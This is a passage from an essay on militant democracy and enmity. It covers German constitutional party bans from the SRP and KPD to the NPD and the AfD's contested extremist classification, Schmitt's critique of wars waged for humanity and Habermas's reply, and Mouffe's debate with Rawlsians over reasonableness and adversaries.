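The Court first applied Article 21(2) to the Socialist Reich Party (SRP), a neo-Nazi party that had won 11 percent of the vote in the state of Lower Saxony in 1951. To do so, it defined the free democratic basic order by a list that includes human rights, the separation of powers, independent courts, and several parties with equal chances and a right to opposition. Schmitt had built his dilemma on the equal chance, and a party could now lose its own chance for attacking that principle. The judges compared the SRP's leaders, programme and internal organisation with those of the Nazi party and found them closely related. In October 1952 they dissolved the SRP, and its deputies lost their seats.

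The case against the Communist Party of Germany (KPD) lasted from November 1951 to August 1956, by which time the party had fallen to 2.2 percent in a federal election. The Court held that a party could be banned only if it both rejected the highest principles of the constitution and had an "actively combative, aggressive attitude" towards the existing order. The party did not need to have committed crimes or have any prospect of success in the near future. The Court regarded a ban as a preventive measure and militant democracy as a constitutional decision that bound the judges. So it dissolved a party that had almost no chance of taking power. In 1957 the European Commission of Human Rights rejected the KPD's complaint on the ground that nobody may use the rights in the European Convention to destroy the rights of others.

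The KPD judgment is hard to explain as a response to danger. Gehrig's *Recht im Kalten Krieg* links it to Cold War anticommunism and West Germany's rivalry with the communist East, and argues that the Court used the two early bans to describe the young republic's political system. The Court described its task more narrowly, saying that it was subject only to the law and decided only according to law (reprinted in German History in Documents and Images, *Das Urteil des Bundesverfassungsgerichts zum Verbot der KPD*). Both descriptions can be true. The judges were applying a published rule, but it left so much open that they had to decide what kind of state West Germany was.

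The judges raised the threshold for a ban in the case of the far-right National Democratic Party (NPD). An attempt to ban it had failed in 2003 because the intelligence services had informants among its leaders. The Bundesrat applied again in 2013. According to the press release of the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2017), the judges found that the NPD wanted to replace the constitutional system with an authoritarian state based on an ethnically defined people, that this aim violated human dignity, and that the party was working towards it systematically. They still refused to ban it because they saw no specific and weighty indications that it would succeed. The party had lost its last seats in a state parliament the year before.

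The Bundesverfassungsgericht explains in the headnotes to the judgment that a ban does not prohibit views or ideology. A party "seeks" to abolish the order only if it acts systematically, in a way that amounts to qualified preparation, and if success is at least possible. The danger need not be specific or near. Theil (2017), in *A Vote of Confidence for the German Democratic Order*, calls the requirement of possible success a clear departure from the earlier case law. Molier and Rijpkema (2018) call it the "potentiality" criterion in the full title of their case note, *Germany's New Militant Democracy Regime*. The requirement moved German law towards Rawls's demand for evidence of danger, but German law still allows a ban much earlier than *Brandenburg v. Ohio* lets an American state punish advocacy.

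Under the 2017 test, the Court probably could not dissolve the militant religious movement in the earlier example while it held only a few council seats. Preaching its doctrine would not be enough to justify dissolution. But if the movement built an organisation to carry the doctrine out and grew large enough that it might govern, the Court could dissolve it even if no member had broken a law.

Parliament responded to the judgment by amending the Basic Law so that the Court can cut off public money from a party with hostile aims, whether or not the party could achieve them. In 2024 the Court cut off funding to the NPD, now called Die Heimat, for six years. The party can still campaign and win seats.

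### The AfD in late 2026

Alternative for Germany (AfD), a right-wing party, is the second-largest in the Bundestag, so it could not escape a ban for being too weak, as the NPD did. In May 2025 Germany's domestic intelligence service raised its classification of the party from a suspected case of extremism to "confirmed right-wing extremist". The service argued that the party's dominant idea of the people, based on ethnicity and descent, leads it to degrade whole groups of the population and violate their human dignity. The AfD sued. Verwaltungsgericht Köln's *Verfassungsschutz darf Alternative für Deutschland vorläufig nicht als gesichert extremistische Bestrebung einstufen* (2026) announced the Cologne administrative court's interim ruling of 26 February 2026, which bars the service from using or publicising the higher classification until the court has decided the main case.

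Berliner Zeitung's *AfD-Einstufung durch Verfassungsschutz vor Gericht* reports that the court found the evidence about the AfD as a whole supported a strong suspicion but not sufficient certainty. The interior ministry did not appeal. The main hearing begins on 10 March 2027, and the domestic intelligence service may bring new evidence. Two higher courts can review the result. Meanwhile, the service may keep watching the AfD as a suspected case, using informants if necessary.

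Other courts have ruled on parts of the same question. taz's *Niedersachsens AfD bleibt rechtsextrem* reports that in October 2026 the higher administrative court in Lüneburg let Lower Saxony's intelligence service keep its own higher classification of the AfD's state branch. The court found it sufficiently certain that the branch wanted to set aside the protection of human dignity. This does not contradict the earlier ruling, since the two concern different organisations and different evidence, and both are provisional. The following month, the Federal Administrative Court held that belonging to an organisation classified as a suspected extremist case is no ground for taking away a gun licence. According to König and Kirsch's *Extremismusverdacht reicht nicht für Waffenentzug*, it added that the intelligence services' classifications do not bind the licensing authorities.

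After the autumn elections in two eastern states, all three bodies that could apply for a ban on the AfD were hesitating, according to Henzler and Steinke's *Kommt Bewegung in die Debatte um ein AfD-Verbotsverfahren?*. Several Social Democratic interior ministers want to prepare an application. The federal interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt of the conservative CSU, says the aim should be to govern the AfD away, not ban it away, according to dpa-AFX's *Bei der Innenministerkonferenz steht ein blauer Elefant im Raum* (2026). The federal and state interior ministers ended their meeting in Hamburg on 4 December without a joint decision, according to Knauth's *Hamburg: IMK ohne AfD-Beschluss* (2026). The AfD's co-leader Alice Weidel expects an application in 2027, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Antrag auf AfD-Verbotsverfahren vor Innenministerkonferenz weiter umstritten* (2026).

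The ministers did agree on precautions. An AfD politician was about to stand for premier of Saxony-Anhalt, which could put an AfD minister at their next meeting. dpa-AFX reports that they dropped their rule of unanimity, so 13 of the 16 states can now decide. The Bundestag had passed a bill allowing limits on intelligence sharing with a state where "overridingly important security interests" are at stake. Similarly, Prussia's governing parties changed the rules for electing a premier in April 1932, shortly before an election they expected to lose. Schmitt would have recognised the premium in both cases. But a 13-state majority is hard for one party to abuse, and the states can challenge the new intelligence rules in court.

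### Who decides under the German rules

German constitutional practice openly takes a side, as critics charge. In the first headnote of the NPD judgment, the Bundesverfassungsgericht describes a party ban as the democratic state's sharpest, though double-edged, weapon against its "organised enemies". The Basic Law's drafters made the value judgements that Van de Wall thinks no neutral state can avoid, but they made them in public and wrote them into the text, so opponents who reject those values cannot complain that they were presented as neutral.

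Schmitt's remaining objection is that constitutional judges must either confine themselves to clear cases or determine the political identity of the people, which in his view only the people may do. The SRP and KPD judgments come close to determining that identity. The change of test in 2017 also supports his objection, because the court gave the same words, "seeks to undermine or abolish", a different meaning. Under the 2017 reading, the KPD of 1956 would probably not have been banned. The judges also owe their posts to the parties already in parliament, since the Bundestag and the Bundesrat elect them by two-thirds majorities.

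But his objection assumes that whoever interprets an open rule can do as he likes, and the record doesn't support this. According to *12 Thesen zum NPD Urteil*, there were five applications for party bans up to 2017, and two succeeded. In 2013 the Bundesrat applied to ban the NPD, which hardly any politician defended. In 2017 the judges agreed that the party was an enemy of the constitution but refused to ban it, and they published their reasons. Schmitt's sovereign, having identified an enemy, would have had no reason to refuse. The Cologne court also ruled against the government's intelligence service.

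A published test applied by a court gives a fairly good answer to who decides a case, but a weaker one to who decides whether to bring it. The three bodies that can apply consist largely of a party's competitors, who may hold back for reasons as political as those for going ahead. Some fear losing in court, and others would rather beat the AfD at the polls. Schmitt's premium survives in that discretion, which favours the government of the day more than any particular reading of Article 21 does.

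The 2017 test also delays bans. The Court can ban only a party that might win, and by then a ban will deprive millions of voters of their choice. The KPD case lasted nearly five years and the second NPD case more than three, long enough for a growing party to reach government before the Court rules. Kelsen's objection has little force against banning a party with 5 percent of the vote, but the objection gets stronger as the party's support grows, and the German rule delays a ban until the objection is close to its strongest.

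## Schmitt's claim that wars for humanity have no limits

A German court can rule that a party is an enemy of the constitution because the state has police to enforce the ruling. No court above states has its own police, and states at war usually each claim to be fighting for justice or humanity. Schmitt thought this was one of the most dangerous claims a government can make. He argued that a war for humanity turns the opponent into an outlaw, and that a war against outlaws has no obvious stopping point.

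### Who speaks for humanity

In *The Concept of the Political*, Schmitt argues that humanity as a whole has no enemy, "at least not on this planet," because an enemy is still a human being. Every war therefore sets some human beings against others. A state that claims to fight for humanity is still one state with its own army and interests, and it has taken for itself a word that applies equally to its enemies. Schmitt adapts a saying of the French anarchist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon: "whoever invokes humanity wants to cheat."

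Schmitt thinks the dishonest claim to fight for humanity makes war worse, because it places the other side outside humanity. An ordinary enemy only has to retreat behind his own borders, but an outlaw of humanity becomes "a monster that must not only be defeated but also utterly destroyed". Schmitt expects this above all in a war to end all wars.

In a footnote, Schmitt cites the seventeenth-century jurist Samuel Pufendorf, who approved of Francis Bacon's remark that nature itself outlaws certain peoples, such as the Indians, because they eat human flesh. Schmitt points out that the Indians of North America were in fact exterminated. He adds that as morality rises, lesser offences may be enough to outlaw a people, perhaps one day even failure to pay its debts. German readers would have thought of reparations. In the Versailles treaty of 1919, the Allies made Germany accept responsibility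 for all war damage, presented the seizure of its colonies as a selfless humanitarian act, and required it to pay compensation.

Schmitt thinks liberals are especially prone to this because they try to describe politics in ethical and economic terms, which include no word for an enemy. He says they condemn war but keep sanctions, punitive expeditions and pacifications, and call the adversary a disturber of the peace. In 1921 the League of Nations listed cutting off a civilian population's food among its economic measures, which count as peaceful in this vocabulary. Petersen argues in *Political Unity and the “Existential Meaning” of Conflict* that liberals who try to escape enmity in this way intensify the conflict.

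The logical point proves less than Schmitt needs. If humanity has no human enemy, then no army is humanity's army, but a government can still fight to stop a massacre and give a reason that other people can check. Schmitt also states the causal claim in a weak and a strong form. He writes that a war in humanity's name "can" be driven to extreme inhumanity, which hardly anyone would dispute, but also that the last war of humanity is "necessarily" unusually inhuman, which is a much bolder claim.

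### The equal enemy of European law

Schmitt supported the argument with a history in *The Nomos of the Earth* (1950). *Nomos* is the Greek word for law, and he uses it for the original division of land on which a legal order rests. In his account, European states ended their religious wars by ceasing to ask whose cause was just. Under what he calls European public law, each sovereign state recognised the others as just enemies (*justi hostes*) because they were sovereign, whatever they were fighting for. War became something like a duel, fought by rules in front of the other states. Third parties could stay neutral, and a defeated ruler could sign a peace treaty without admitting guilt.

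No ruler stood above these states to restrain them. In *From Nomos to Hegung*, Jacques proposes that the limiting of war (*Hegung* in German) plays the role in Schmitt's international order that the sovereign plays within a state.

Schmitt thought the old order began to collapse in the First World War. According to *Zu Carl Schmitts Geschichtsbild nach dem Zweiten Weltkrieg* (2006), he dated the new order from the Allied declarations of war on Germany and thought the Versailles conference, the League, the 1928 Kellogg Pact and the Nuremberg trials consolidated it. In each case the victors or treaty-makers treated war as an offence. If one side is a criminal, the other is punishing it, and a neutral state looks like an accomplice. Schmitt regarded this as a return to the medieval doctrine of just war, but without the Church, whose authority had once helped to settle which wars were just.

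Schmitt also blamed weapons for unlimited war. An occupying army has to keep some order among the people it rules, but a bomber crew has no dealings with the people it bombs. He thought that a power with such superior weapons readily takes its superiority as proof that its cause is just, and treats the other side as criminals to justify using those weapons. On this account, moral language can be a result of unlimited war as well as a cause.

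In *The Theory of the Partisan*, Schmitt (2004) acknowledges that European public law pushed civil war and colonial war to the margins. In 1904, when European states still recognised one another as just enemies, General Lothar von Trotha announced in German South West Africa that his troops would shoot every Herero man, armed or not, and drive away the women and children. Schmitt accuses liberals of putting their opponents outside humanity, but the order he mourned protected only its member states and left out most of humanity.

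### Great spaces

Schmitt developed his own alternative to universal law earlier, under the Nazis. Schmitt (2011), an English collection, contains a 1937 essay against the "discriminating" concept of war, which lets outsiders declare one side just and the other unjust, and the 1939–1941 essay in which he proposed the alternative. He modeled it on the Monroe Doctrine of 1823, in which the United States warned European powers to stay out of the Americas. The world would consist of several "great spaces" (*Großräume*), each led by a power whose political idea shaped the region.

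Schmitt presented the theory in Kiel in April 1939, about two weeks after German troops had entered Prague. The essay's title includes a ban on intervention by "spatially foreign powers", which does not apply to the leading power itself. Under this scheme, Britain had no right to defend Poland, but Germany could intervene there largely as it wished. Seven years earlier, Schmitt had insisted that a free people chooses its own enemies. He now denied that choice to most of Central and Eastern Europe and presented the denial as a principle of international law.

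The theory justified German expansion more than it guided it. Hitler didn't need a jurist's advice to invade, and lawyers in the SS found Schmitt's version insufficiently racial. But Schmitt kept revising the essay as the German armies advanced. This doesn't refute his criticism of wars for humanity, but it shows that a ruler can claim to act for a region as dishonestly as he can claim to act for humanity.

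### Real and absolute enemies

Schmitt distinguishes three kinds of enmity in *The Theory of the Partisan*, which grew out of two lectures he gave in Spain in 1962. Conventional enmity belongs to wars between regular armies, which clearly separate war from peace, soldiers from civilians, and enemies from criminals.

Real enmity appeared in Spain in 1808. After Napoleon had defeated the regular Spanish army, perhaps 50,000 irregular fighters tied down about 250,000 French soldiers. Schmitt says the modern partisan expects neither justice nor mercy. Both sides in Spain were extremely cruel, but Schmitt thinks the fighters' aim still limited the war. They were defending their home soil, so they had no reason to follow the invader to Paris once he left.

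Absolute enmity has no such boundary. Schmitt associates it above all with Lenin, for whom the enemy was a class spread across the world, with no homeland to which it could retreat. A peasant who takes up a rifle for his village may then find himself serving a world revolution whose distant leaders arm or abandon him as suits their plans. Schmitt feared that nuclear weapons would also lead to absolute enmity, because people prepared to destroy whole populations would have to believe those populations were worthless or else think themselves monsters.

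The limit set by home soil is not very reliable. A writer on the Telos Press blog objects that revolutions, civil wars and colonial occupations are really about the structure of the public sphere, which Schmitt's attention to land obscures. In a civil war both sides are usually at home, and neither can end the conflict by leaving.

### Unlimited wars for nation and race

If appeals to humanity removed the limits from war, wars for a nation or a race should have kept those limits more often. Germany's war in the East is a counterexample. In March 1941 Hitler told his generals that a Communist soldier was no comrade, before the battle or after it. Roughly three million of the 5.7 million Soviet soldiers the Germans captured died in captivity, of hunger, cold, disease and shooting. The regime also murdered some six million Jews, who had no army or territory and were at war with nobody. Nazi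 propagandists did claim to be saving Europe from Bolshevism, but the regime chose most of its victims by descent and denied that a common humanity gave them any claim to protection.

Schmitt's own examples support this. As one of the great outbreaks of modern enmity, he quotes the German writer Heinrich von Kleist, who said of the French "Exterminate them", for the Last Judgment will not ask why. He thinks the fiercest was Oliver Cromwell's 1656 speech against Spain, in which Cromwell said that God had put the enmity in Spain. Kleist hated on behalf of his nation, and Cromwell on behalf of his nation and his faith. Schmitt presents such moments, when a people clearly recognises its enemy, as the high points of politics. Nothing in his concept of the political made those enmities stop short of extermination, so the restraint he admired must have come from elsewhere, such as law, a balance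 of power or exhaustion.

Schmitt widened the charge after the war. Suuronen's *The Rise of the Homme Machine* discusses *The Tyranny of Values* (1960), where Schmitt argues that people now see the enemy only as the bearer of foreign values, which they must destroy. Schmitt finds this pattern in a 1920 book by Karl Binding and Alfred Hoche that argued for permitting the killing of people deemed "unworthy of life". He links that way of thinking to the Nazi state, Western liberalism and Soviet communism.

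This version fits the evidence better, because the danger it describes lies in any doctrine that grades human beings by worth. But it removes the special objection to appeals to humanity, and in one respect it supports them. Someone who believes that all people share a basic status has a reason to stop killing once the other side surrenders. In the Second World War the Allies demanded unconditional surrender, burned Hamburg, Dresden and Tokyo, and dropped two atomic bombs, much as Schmitt would have predicted. Afterwards they put some of the enemy's leaders on trial, and by 1955 West Germany was a member of NATO. Hitler would not have accepted surrender from Jews on any terms.

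More recent wars fit the theory unevenly. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in the name of human rights, then settled with Slobodan Milošević, whom an international tribunal had indicted less than two weeks earlier and who stayed in office for another year. Anyone who applies Schmitt's history to Kosovo and Iraq also has to explain the fifty years before them. *Zu Carl Schmitts Geschichtsbild nach dem Zweiten Weltkrieg* suggests that the Cold War had prevented a full moralisation of international politics. That is plausible as an account of what the two blocs did, but both spoke in the name of mankind throughout, so fear of the other side's weapons probably limited them more than their choice of words did.

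### The world state and the search for neutral ground

Schmitt argues that a state that included everybody, and so had no foreign enemy, would not be a state. A political community exists only alongside others, so the political world is always a "pluriverse". If people were ever so united that even civil war was inconceivable, they would be associated like the tenants of one building or the passengers on one bus. That much follows from his definitions, and a liberal could welcome it.

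Schmitt makes a more serious argument about the League of Nations. To end war, a league would have to take the right to make war away from every group on earth without taking over that right itself. If it keeps the right, it is a coalition with enemies of its own, whatever it calls its campaigns. Schmitt does not explore what would happen if nobody held the right, but presumably nobody could then stop a group that rearmed. He concludes that the League of his day had not abolished war and had made some wars easier by declaring them legitimate.

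Police use force every day without treating burglars as enemies, and a critic can ask why a world police could not do the same. Schmitt would answer that police depend on a settled order in which most people agree about what counts as a crime, and that no such agreement exists across the world. But European countries also lacked such agreement until they built it, so its absence across the world today may not be permanent.

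In "The Age of Neutralizations and Depoliticizations", a 1929 lecture printed with the English edition of *The Concept of the Political*, Schmitt explains why he expected the search for common ground to fail. After the religious wars, educated Europeans stopped looking to theology for agreement and turned to metaphysics and natural science, where they hoped reason could settle disputes. In the eighteenth century they turned to morality and education, and in the nineteenth to economics. Each time, people began to fight over the neutral subject once it became the centre of public life. The old rule that the ruler of a territory chose its religion gave way to the idea that each nation should have its own state. By 1929 the Soviet Union had applied the old rule to economic systems.

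Schmitt thinks technology cannot be neutral precisely because it serves everyone. It had looked like the last neutral ground, since a radio will carry any message and the post will deliver any parcel. But this also means that anyone can use it as a weapon, and no technical principle determines who should use it or for what. The printing press had led to freedom of the press, whereas in Schmitt's day radio was a monopoly and film was censored. He expected the character of the century to depend on which politics proved strong enough to master the new machines, and on the friends and enemies that formed around them.

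The history is schematic, as Schmitt partly admits when he limits it to four centuries of European elites and denies that it is a general law. It also helps liberals, because Europeans largely stopped fighting one another over doctrine once they had made it a private matter. New conflicts arose elsewhere, but Schmitt does not show that the total amount of enmity stayed the same, and settling one deadly quarrel is worthwhile even if another follows.

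His point about technology holds up better today. In *The Theory of the Partisan*, he describes technocrats who expect irregular fighters to disappear from a well-run world as dogs disappear from the motorway. He asks what guarantees that modern means of destruction will always fall into the right hands. According to Suuronen, he went further in his post-war diaries, fearing that people bent on complete security would use biotechnology to remake human nature.

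### Habermas's reply

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas wrote the best-known liberal answer to Schmitt's argument about humanity, which he addressed directly in a 1995 essay on Kant's plan for perpetual peace. Teschke recalls in *Decisions and Indecisions* that in 1989 Habermas had wrongly thought Schmitt unlikely to prove as contagious in the English-speaking world as Nietzsche or Heidegger.

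Habermas grants that governments are dangerous when they apply moral judgments directly to their enemies. A state that regards itself as the agent of the good and its opponent as evil has no internal reason for restraint. But he thinks Schmitt has misunderstood human rights. People justify them by moral argument, but they are legal rights, which citizens can claim in court, and the law does not treat wrongdoers as morally outraged people do. A defendant knows the charge, has a lawyer, counts as innocent until convicted, and serves a limited sentence for a particular act. Calling someone a criminal in this sense does not expel him from humanity. Habermas therefore proposes to remedy moralised war with more law, through international courts and a reformed United Nations that could prosecute human rights violations much as a state prosecutes crimes.

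This is a good answer to Schmitt's claim that an enemy who becomes a criminal loses all protection, because he confused the criminal with the outlaw. He came close to conceding the point. In a 1945 legal opinion for the industrialist Friedrich Flick, he argued that aggressive war had not been a punishable crime in 1939, but that the planned killing of defenceless people deserved punishment. If so, a court can condemn those who organised such killing without declaring their whole people an enemy of mankind.

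Procedure does less to settle who enforces the law. When NATO bombed Yugoslavia without the Security Council's authorisation, Habermas defended the intervention in *Bestiality and Humanity* (1999) as an anticipation of a world law that did not yet exist, though he warned that such self-authorisation must not become the rule. Schmitt would have seen this as a group of states acting in the name of a universal order that the rest of the world had not authorised. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia did have jurisdiction over NATO's conduct, but it depended on NATO members for money and arrests. In 2000 its prosecutor decided not to open an investigation into the bombing, a decision that may have been legally correct but that few people expected to go the other way.

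Habermas later pointed to the European Union, whose members keep their own police and armies but mostly obey EU law, although no European army enforces it. Schmitt's own history of European public law supports this point, since that law also restrained states without a ruler above them. But it only required states to fight by the rules, and never to accept that their wars were crimes. A human rights order requires governments to hand over their own leaders, and obedience to that kind of law is much harder to get without force. The European Union also developed among states that no longer expected to fight each other and that relied on American protection.

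Enforcing the law only against the weak is unfair, but it doesn't make the convicted innocent, and a law with gaps can still give victims a case and soldiers a reason to refuse an order. Habermas's proposal is therefore an improvement on war in the name of humanity, though it doesn't remove the enforcer's privilege. Five states can still veto Security Council action against themselves or their allies, and the veto can't be abolished without their consent. Schmitt's great spaces would give one dominant power in each region even more freedom, and the peoples under that power would have no court to complain to.

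## Mouffe on the "unreasonable", and on adversaries and enemies

Schmitt accused governments that fight in the name of humanity of claiming a word that belongs equally to their enemies. In *The Democratic Paradox*, Mouffe (2000) makes a related charge against liberals who call their domestic opponents unreasonable. She mainly criticizes Rawls's distinction between reasonable and unreasonable doctrines.

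### What Mouffe objects to in Rawls

Rawls defines reasonable people by their readiness to keep to fair terms of cooperation, and Mouffe reads this as an indirect way of saying that they accept the fundamentals of liberalism. She thinks "reasonable" separates doctrines that let liberal principles govern public life from doctrines that would displace them. She says that in drawing this line, Rawls presents "what is really a political decision" as a moral requirement. She also finds his argument circular, because he promises a consensus among reasonable people but has already defined them as people who accept liberal principles.

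Mouffe does not want to admit the anti-liberals. Rawls holds that a society cannot be pluralist about its own basic principles, and Mouffe writes, "I have no quarrel with him on this issue." She argues that opposed principles of legitimacy cannot coexist in one political association without putting the state itself in doubt. In the earlier example, the country cannot both protect citizens who leave a religion and make leaving it a crime. The majority has to keep the movement from setting the law, and Mouffe would want it to say openly that it is defending one kind of regime against another.

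The wording matters to Mouffe because it affects how much citizens may dispute afterwards. In what Rawls calls a constitutional consensus, people agree on voting, political speech and the procedures of government, but they go on arguing about what their rights include. He thinks such arguments cause insecurity and hostility, so he prefers an overlapping consensus, in which people with different religions and philosophies also share a conception of justice that settles what the rights are. Mouffe thinks the argument about what the rights include is the substance of democratic politics. Two citizens may both believe in liberty and equality and still disagree about whether a rich donor's campaign spending is free speech or an unfair advantage. If justice has one correct interpretation, one of them is simply mistaken, and anyone who keeps objecting looks irrational. She calls Rawls's well-ordered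 society a "dangerous utopia of reconciliation".

Mouffe also fears a backlash. In *Politics and Passions* (2002), she argues that public debate now sorts positions into right and wrong rather than left and right. Voters who want a real alternative then stop voting, or turn to right-wing populist parties, which are often the only ones to attack the consensus. This is plausible for countries where the main parties had moved close together. But right-wing populists have also done well in the United States, where the two main parties disagree sharply, so a shortage of conflict cannot be the whole explanation.

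### Hegemony and the constitutive outside

Mouffe understands a "political decision" in terms of hegemony, a concept she developed with Laclau, rather than as the act of a sovereign, as in Schmitt. Hegemony is a temporary settlement of power that comes to look like the natural order. Wrocławski (2018), in *The Limits of Political Contestation and Plurality*, explains it as one particular set of practices, ways of speaking and identities coming to stand for the whole community. Nobody needs to have decided on this settlement, and few of the teachers, judges, journalists and party officials who maintain it think of themselves as deciding anything.

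Her main example is from the 1990s, when Tony Blair in Britain and Gerhard Schröder in Germany led parties of the left back into government while treating globalisation as a fate to which people had to adapt. Mouffe regards this as the hegemony of neo-liberalism, in which strong property rights and free markets had become common sense and social democrats made small adjustments within limits their opponents had set. Liberal democracies also use human rights to limit what a majority may do. They usually present these limits as non-negotiable, but she points out that the limits depend on how people interpret human rights at the time.

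So the exclusions of a liberal order may have no particular author or date, which makes them harder to notice than a sovereign's decree. They are also easier to undo, because a movement can challenge a hegemony at any time by organising, persuading people and winning elections, whereas Schmitt's sovereign appears in an emergency.

Mouffe has a more abstract argument that every order excludes somebody. It rests on the idea of a "constitutive outside", which she takes from the French philosopher Jacques Derrida. A group gets its identity partly from its difference from what it is not. "Protestant", for instance, would mean little if there had never been a Catholic Church. The group therefore needs this outside to have an identity, but the outside also keeps that identity from ever being complete, because it shows that people could have drawn the boundary elsewhere. She concludes that a consensus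 without exclusion is impossible in principle. Mouffe (2013) repeats the conclusion in *Agonistics*, where she argues that any order expresses power relations and that people should give up the hope of a fully reconciled society.

She uses this against Habermas as well as Rawls. Habermas and his followers think that norms are valid if everyone affected could agree to them in free and equal discussion. They admit that real discussions fall short, but they blame practical obstacles. Mouffe replies that the obstacle lies in democracy itself, because a people cannot govern itself until something has settled who belongs to it, and a discussion open to all mankind would have no such people. This is a good point about where democratic decisions start, but it is weaker as an objection to the political theorist Seyla Benhabib, whose version of the theory Mouffe quotes. Benhabib lets anyone left out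 of a discussion challenge their exclusion by showing that the proposed rule affects them, which is close to the open contest over boundaries that Mouffe herself wants.

The idea of a constitutive outside also shows less than its role in Mouffe's theory suggests. A chess club needs non-members, but it doesn't need enemies, and it does non-members no wrong by existing. Mouffe partly agrees, since she says that an "us" and a "them" become friend and enemy only under certain conditions, which democratic politics should make rarer. But then we can't use the argument to tell which exclusions are harmless, which are necessary and which are unjust.

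Mouffe's account of power and reason has a similar gap. Fossen (2008), in *Agonistic Critiques of Liberalism*, separates two claims that she does not always keep apart. The first is that any appeal to reason is only an expression of power, and the second is that reason is never free of power but keeps some critical force. Mouffe sometimes seems to hold the first, but then her own criticism of Rawls would also be only an expression of power. The second is enough for her purpose, because it implies that people who appeal to reason may be wrong about the limits of the reasonable and should let others challenge them.

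### How Rawlsians reply

The American philosopher Charles Larmore, whom Mouffe criticises alongside Rawls, gives the most direct answer to the charge of disguise. In *The Moral Basis of Political Liberalism* (1999), he argues that liberals seek principles everyone can accept because they respect persons, meaning that they will not simply force people who are able to think and act for reasons. This commitment is moral and does not depend on everyone's agreement. A liberal who follows Larmore can therefore openly take a side, telling the movement in the example that its programme is unacceptable on the moral ground that it would deny other people this respect.

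Jonathan Quong answers the charge of circularity in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011). On his view, political liberalism is meant to work out whether people who already accept free and equal citizenship, but disagree about almost everything else, could justify laws to one another. The definition of "reasonable" specifies who these people are. The argument would be circular only if Rawls meant to prove liberalism to people who reject free and equal citizenship, and Quong thinks he did not.

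In these replies, Larmore and Quong both concede part of Mouffe's point by admitting that liberals take a side. Their replies also expose a weak step in her argument. She writes as if a political decision could not also be a moral requirement. When a parliament abolishes slavery, it uses power against slaveholders who object, and it does so for a moral reason. She would have to show that the moral reason is false or makes no difference, and the use of power does not show either.

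Other Rawlsians say that Mouffe misdescribes what happens to dissenters. Cunningham Matamoros (2017), in *Pluralismo y derecho al disenso*, collects replies by Alexander Kaufman and Alessandro Ferrara and adds his own. Kaufman argues that she confuses the grounds on which citizens support an overlapping consensus with the limits of public reason. Public reason is Rawls's term for the arguments, based on political values others could share, that citizens and officials owe one another on constitutional questions and basic justice. The duty is moral, not legal, because a law enforcing it would violate free speech. In churches, universities and newspapers, people may argue from any doctrine they like.

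Ferrara concludes that the state has no ground to coerce someone who attacks the prevailing conception of justice on the basis of an unreasonable doctrine but breaks no law. If he does break the law, the state may act as it would against a reasonable person who did the same. Ferrara also denies that "reasonable" means "liberal", since Rawls ties the word to reciprocity, the willingness to offer terms that others could accept as free and equal citizens. Rawls lists a Catholic conception of the common good among the views that can supply public reasons if people express it in terms of political values.

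Cunningham Matamoros adds that dissent is part of public reason as Rawls describes it, because citizens are supposed to keep checking whether their principles satisfy reciprocity. A society that defended its conception of justice against all criticism would fail Rawls's standard. Rawls also defends peaceful civil disobedience.

The Rawlsians are right about the treatment of dissenters. Mouffe says that an unreasonable person who wants to disrupt the consensus will have to submit "through coercion", but she gives too little weight to the difference between disrupting it by argument and by crime. She notices that Rawls expects several liberal conceptions to compete, which looks much like the contest she asks for, but she dismisses this because Rawls regards it as second best.

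Liberals do differ in how far they protect dissenters. Quong gives unreasonable citizens the ordinary rights of citizenship but argues that these rights do not cover activity aimed at undermining the freedom and equality of others. On his view, the state might stop a party's recruiting drive that Rawls would probably leave alone until there was a constitutional crisis. Mouffe's question about who decides has more force against Quong than against Rawls, because Quong's view requires an official to judge what the activity is aimed at.

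### Enemies and adversaries

Mouffe's account of adversaries is a reply to an argument that Schmitt made in a 1926 preface to *The Crisis of Parliamentary Democracy*. He held that democracy treats equals equally and unequals unequally, so it needs a homogeneous people. Even a state that gives all its citizens the same vote denies the vote to foreigners. What the people have in common can vary, and it was religion for the English sects of the seventeenth century but has mostly been nationality since the nineteenth. Liberals hold that all human beings are equal, but in his view this gives a state no way to determine who its citizens are. He concluded that the democratic and liberal principles negate each other.

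Mouffe agrees that liberal democracy joins two traditions that do not fit together perfectly. The liberal tradition stands for the rule of law and individual rights, and the democratic one for equality and rule by the people. But she thinks the friction is useful. The democratic tradition gives rights to an actual people who can exercise them, and the liberal appeal to humanity lets outsiders, or insiders with fewer rights, argue that the boundary of that people is unjust. The campaigns for women's votes drew on both traditions, as their leaders used universal language to challenge a definition of the people that excluded women.

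Mouffe thinks Schmitt offers a false choice between a people with no divisions and a pluralism that dissolves the state. His argument treats the people's unity as a fact that politics merely recognises. Yet he also fears that parties and interest groups will destroy this unity, and if politics can destroy it, then presumably politics has to create it. Mouffe replaces his homogeneity with "commonality", a bond strong enough to form a people but compatible with many religions, moralities and parties. Citizens keep arguing about who they are, and those now seen as "them" may form the government after the next election.

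Mouffe distinguishes antagonism, a struggle between enemies who share no common ground and deny each other's legitimacy, from agonism, a struggle between adversaries. An adversary is "somebody whose ideas we combat" but whose right to defend them we do not question. Adversaries share an allegiance to liberty and equality but disagree about what those words mean, which Mouffe calls a "conflictual consensus". Her examples are the liberal-conservative, social-democratic, neo-liberal and radical-democratic ideas of citizenship.

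For Mouffe, adversaries are more than competitors for office. She thinks no argument can finally settle which reading of liberty and equality is right, so something of the enemy remains in the adversary. She sees compromises as pauses in the conflict. Changing sides, in her view, is more like a conversion than rational persuasion, and she compares it to a scientist adopting a new paradigm in Thomas Kuhn's account of scientific revolutions. She therefore wants parties to give people something to identify with and feel strongly about. Drawing on the later Wittgenstein, she argues that citizens become attached to democracy more by taking part in its practices than by hearing proofs that it is rational.

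She also rejects unlimited pluralism. Someone who celebrates every difference cannot object to the difference between masters and servants. Unlimited pluralism also leaves each group to press its own claims, with no common "we" that could change the power relations between them.

Jones (2014), in *Chantal Mouffe's Agonistic Project*, compares adversaries to chess players with very different styles who accept the same rules. The comparison shows what adversaries share but overstates their agreement, because Mouffe's adversaries disagree about what equality requires, which is part of the rules. Jones also points out that chess players must first want to play. He thinks Mouffe does not explain why enemies would come to see each other as adversaries, and that her model may be hardest to adopt in the deeply divided societies that most need it. Mouffe's partial answer is that institutions and practices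 form democratic citizens. But people who are already shooting at each other usually need a ceasefire before such practices can start, and she says little about how to get one.

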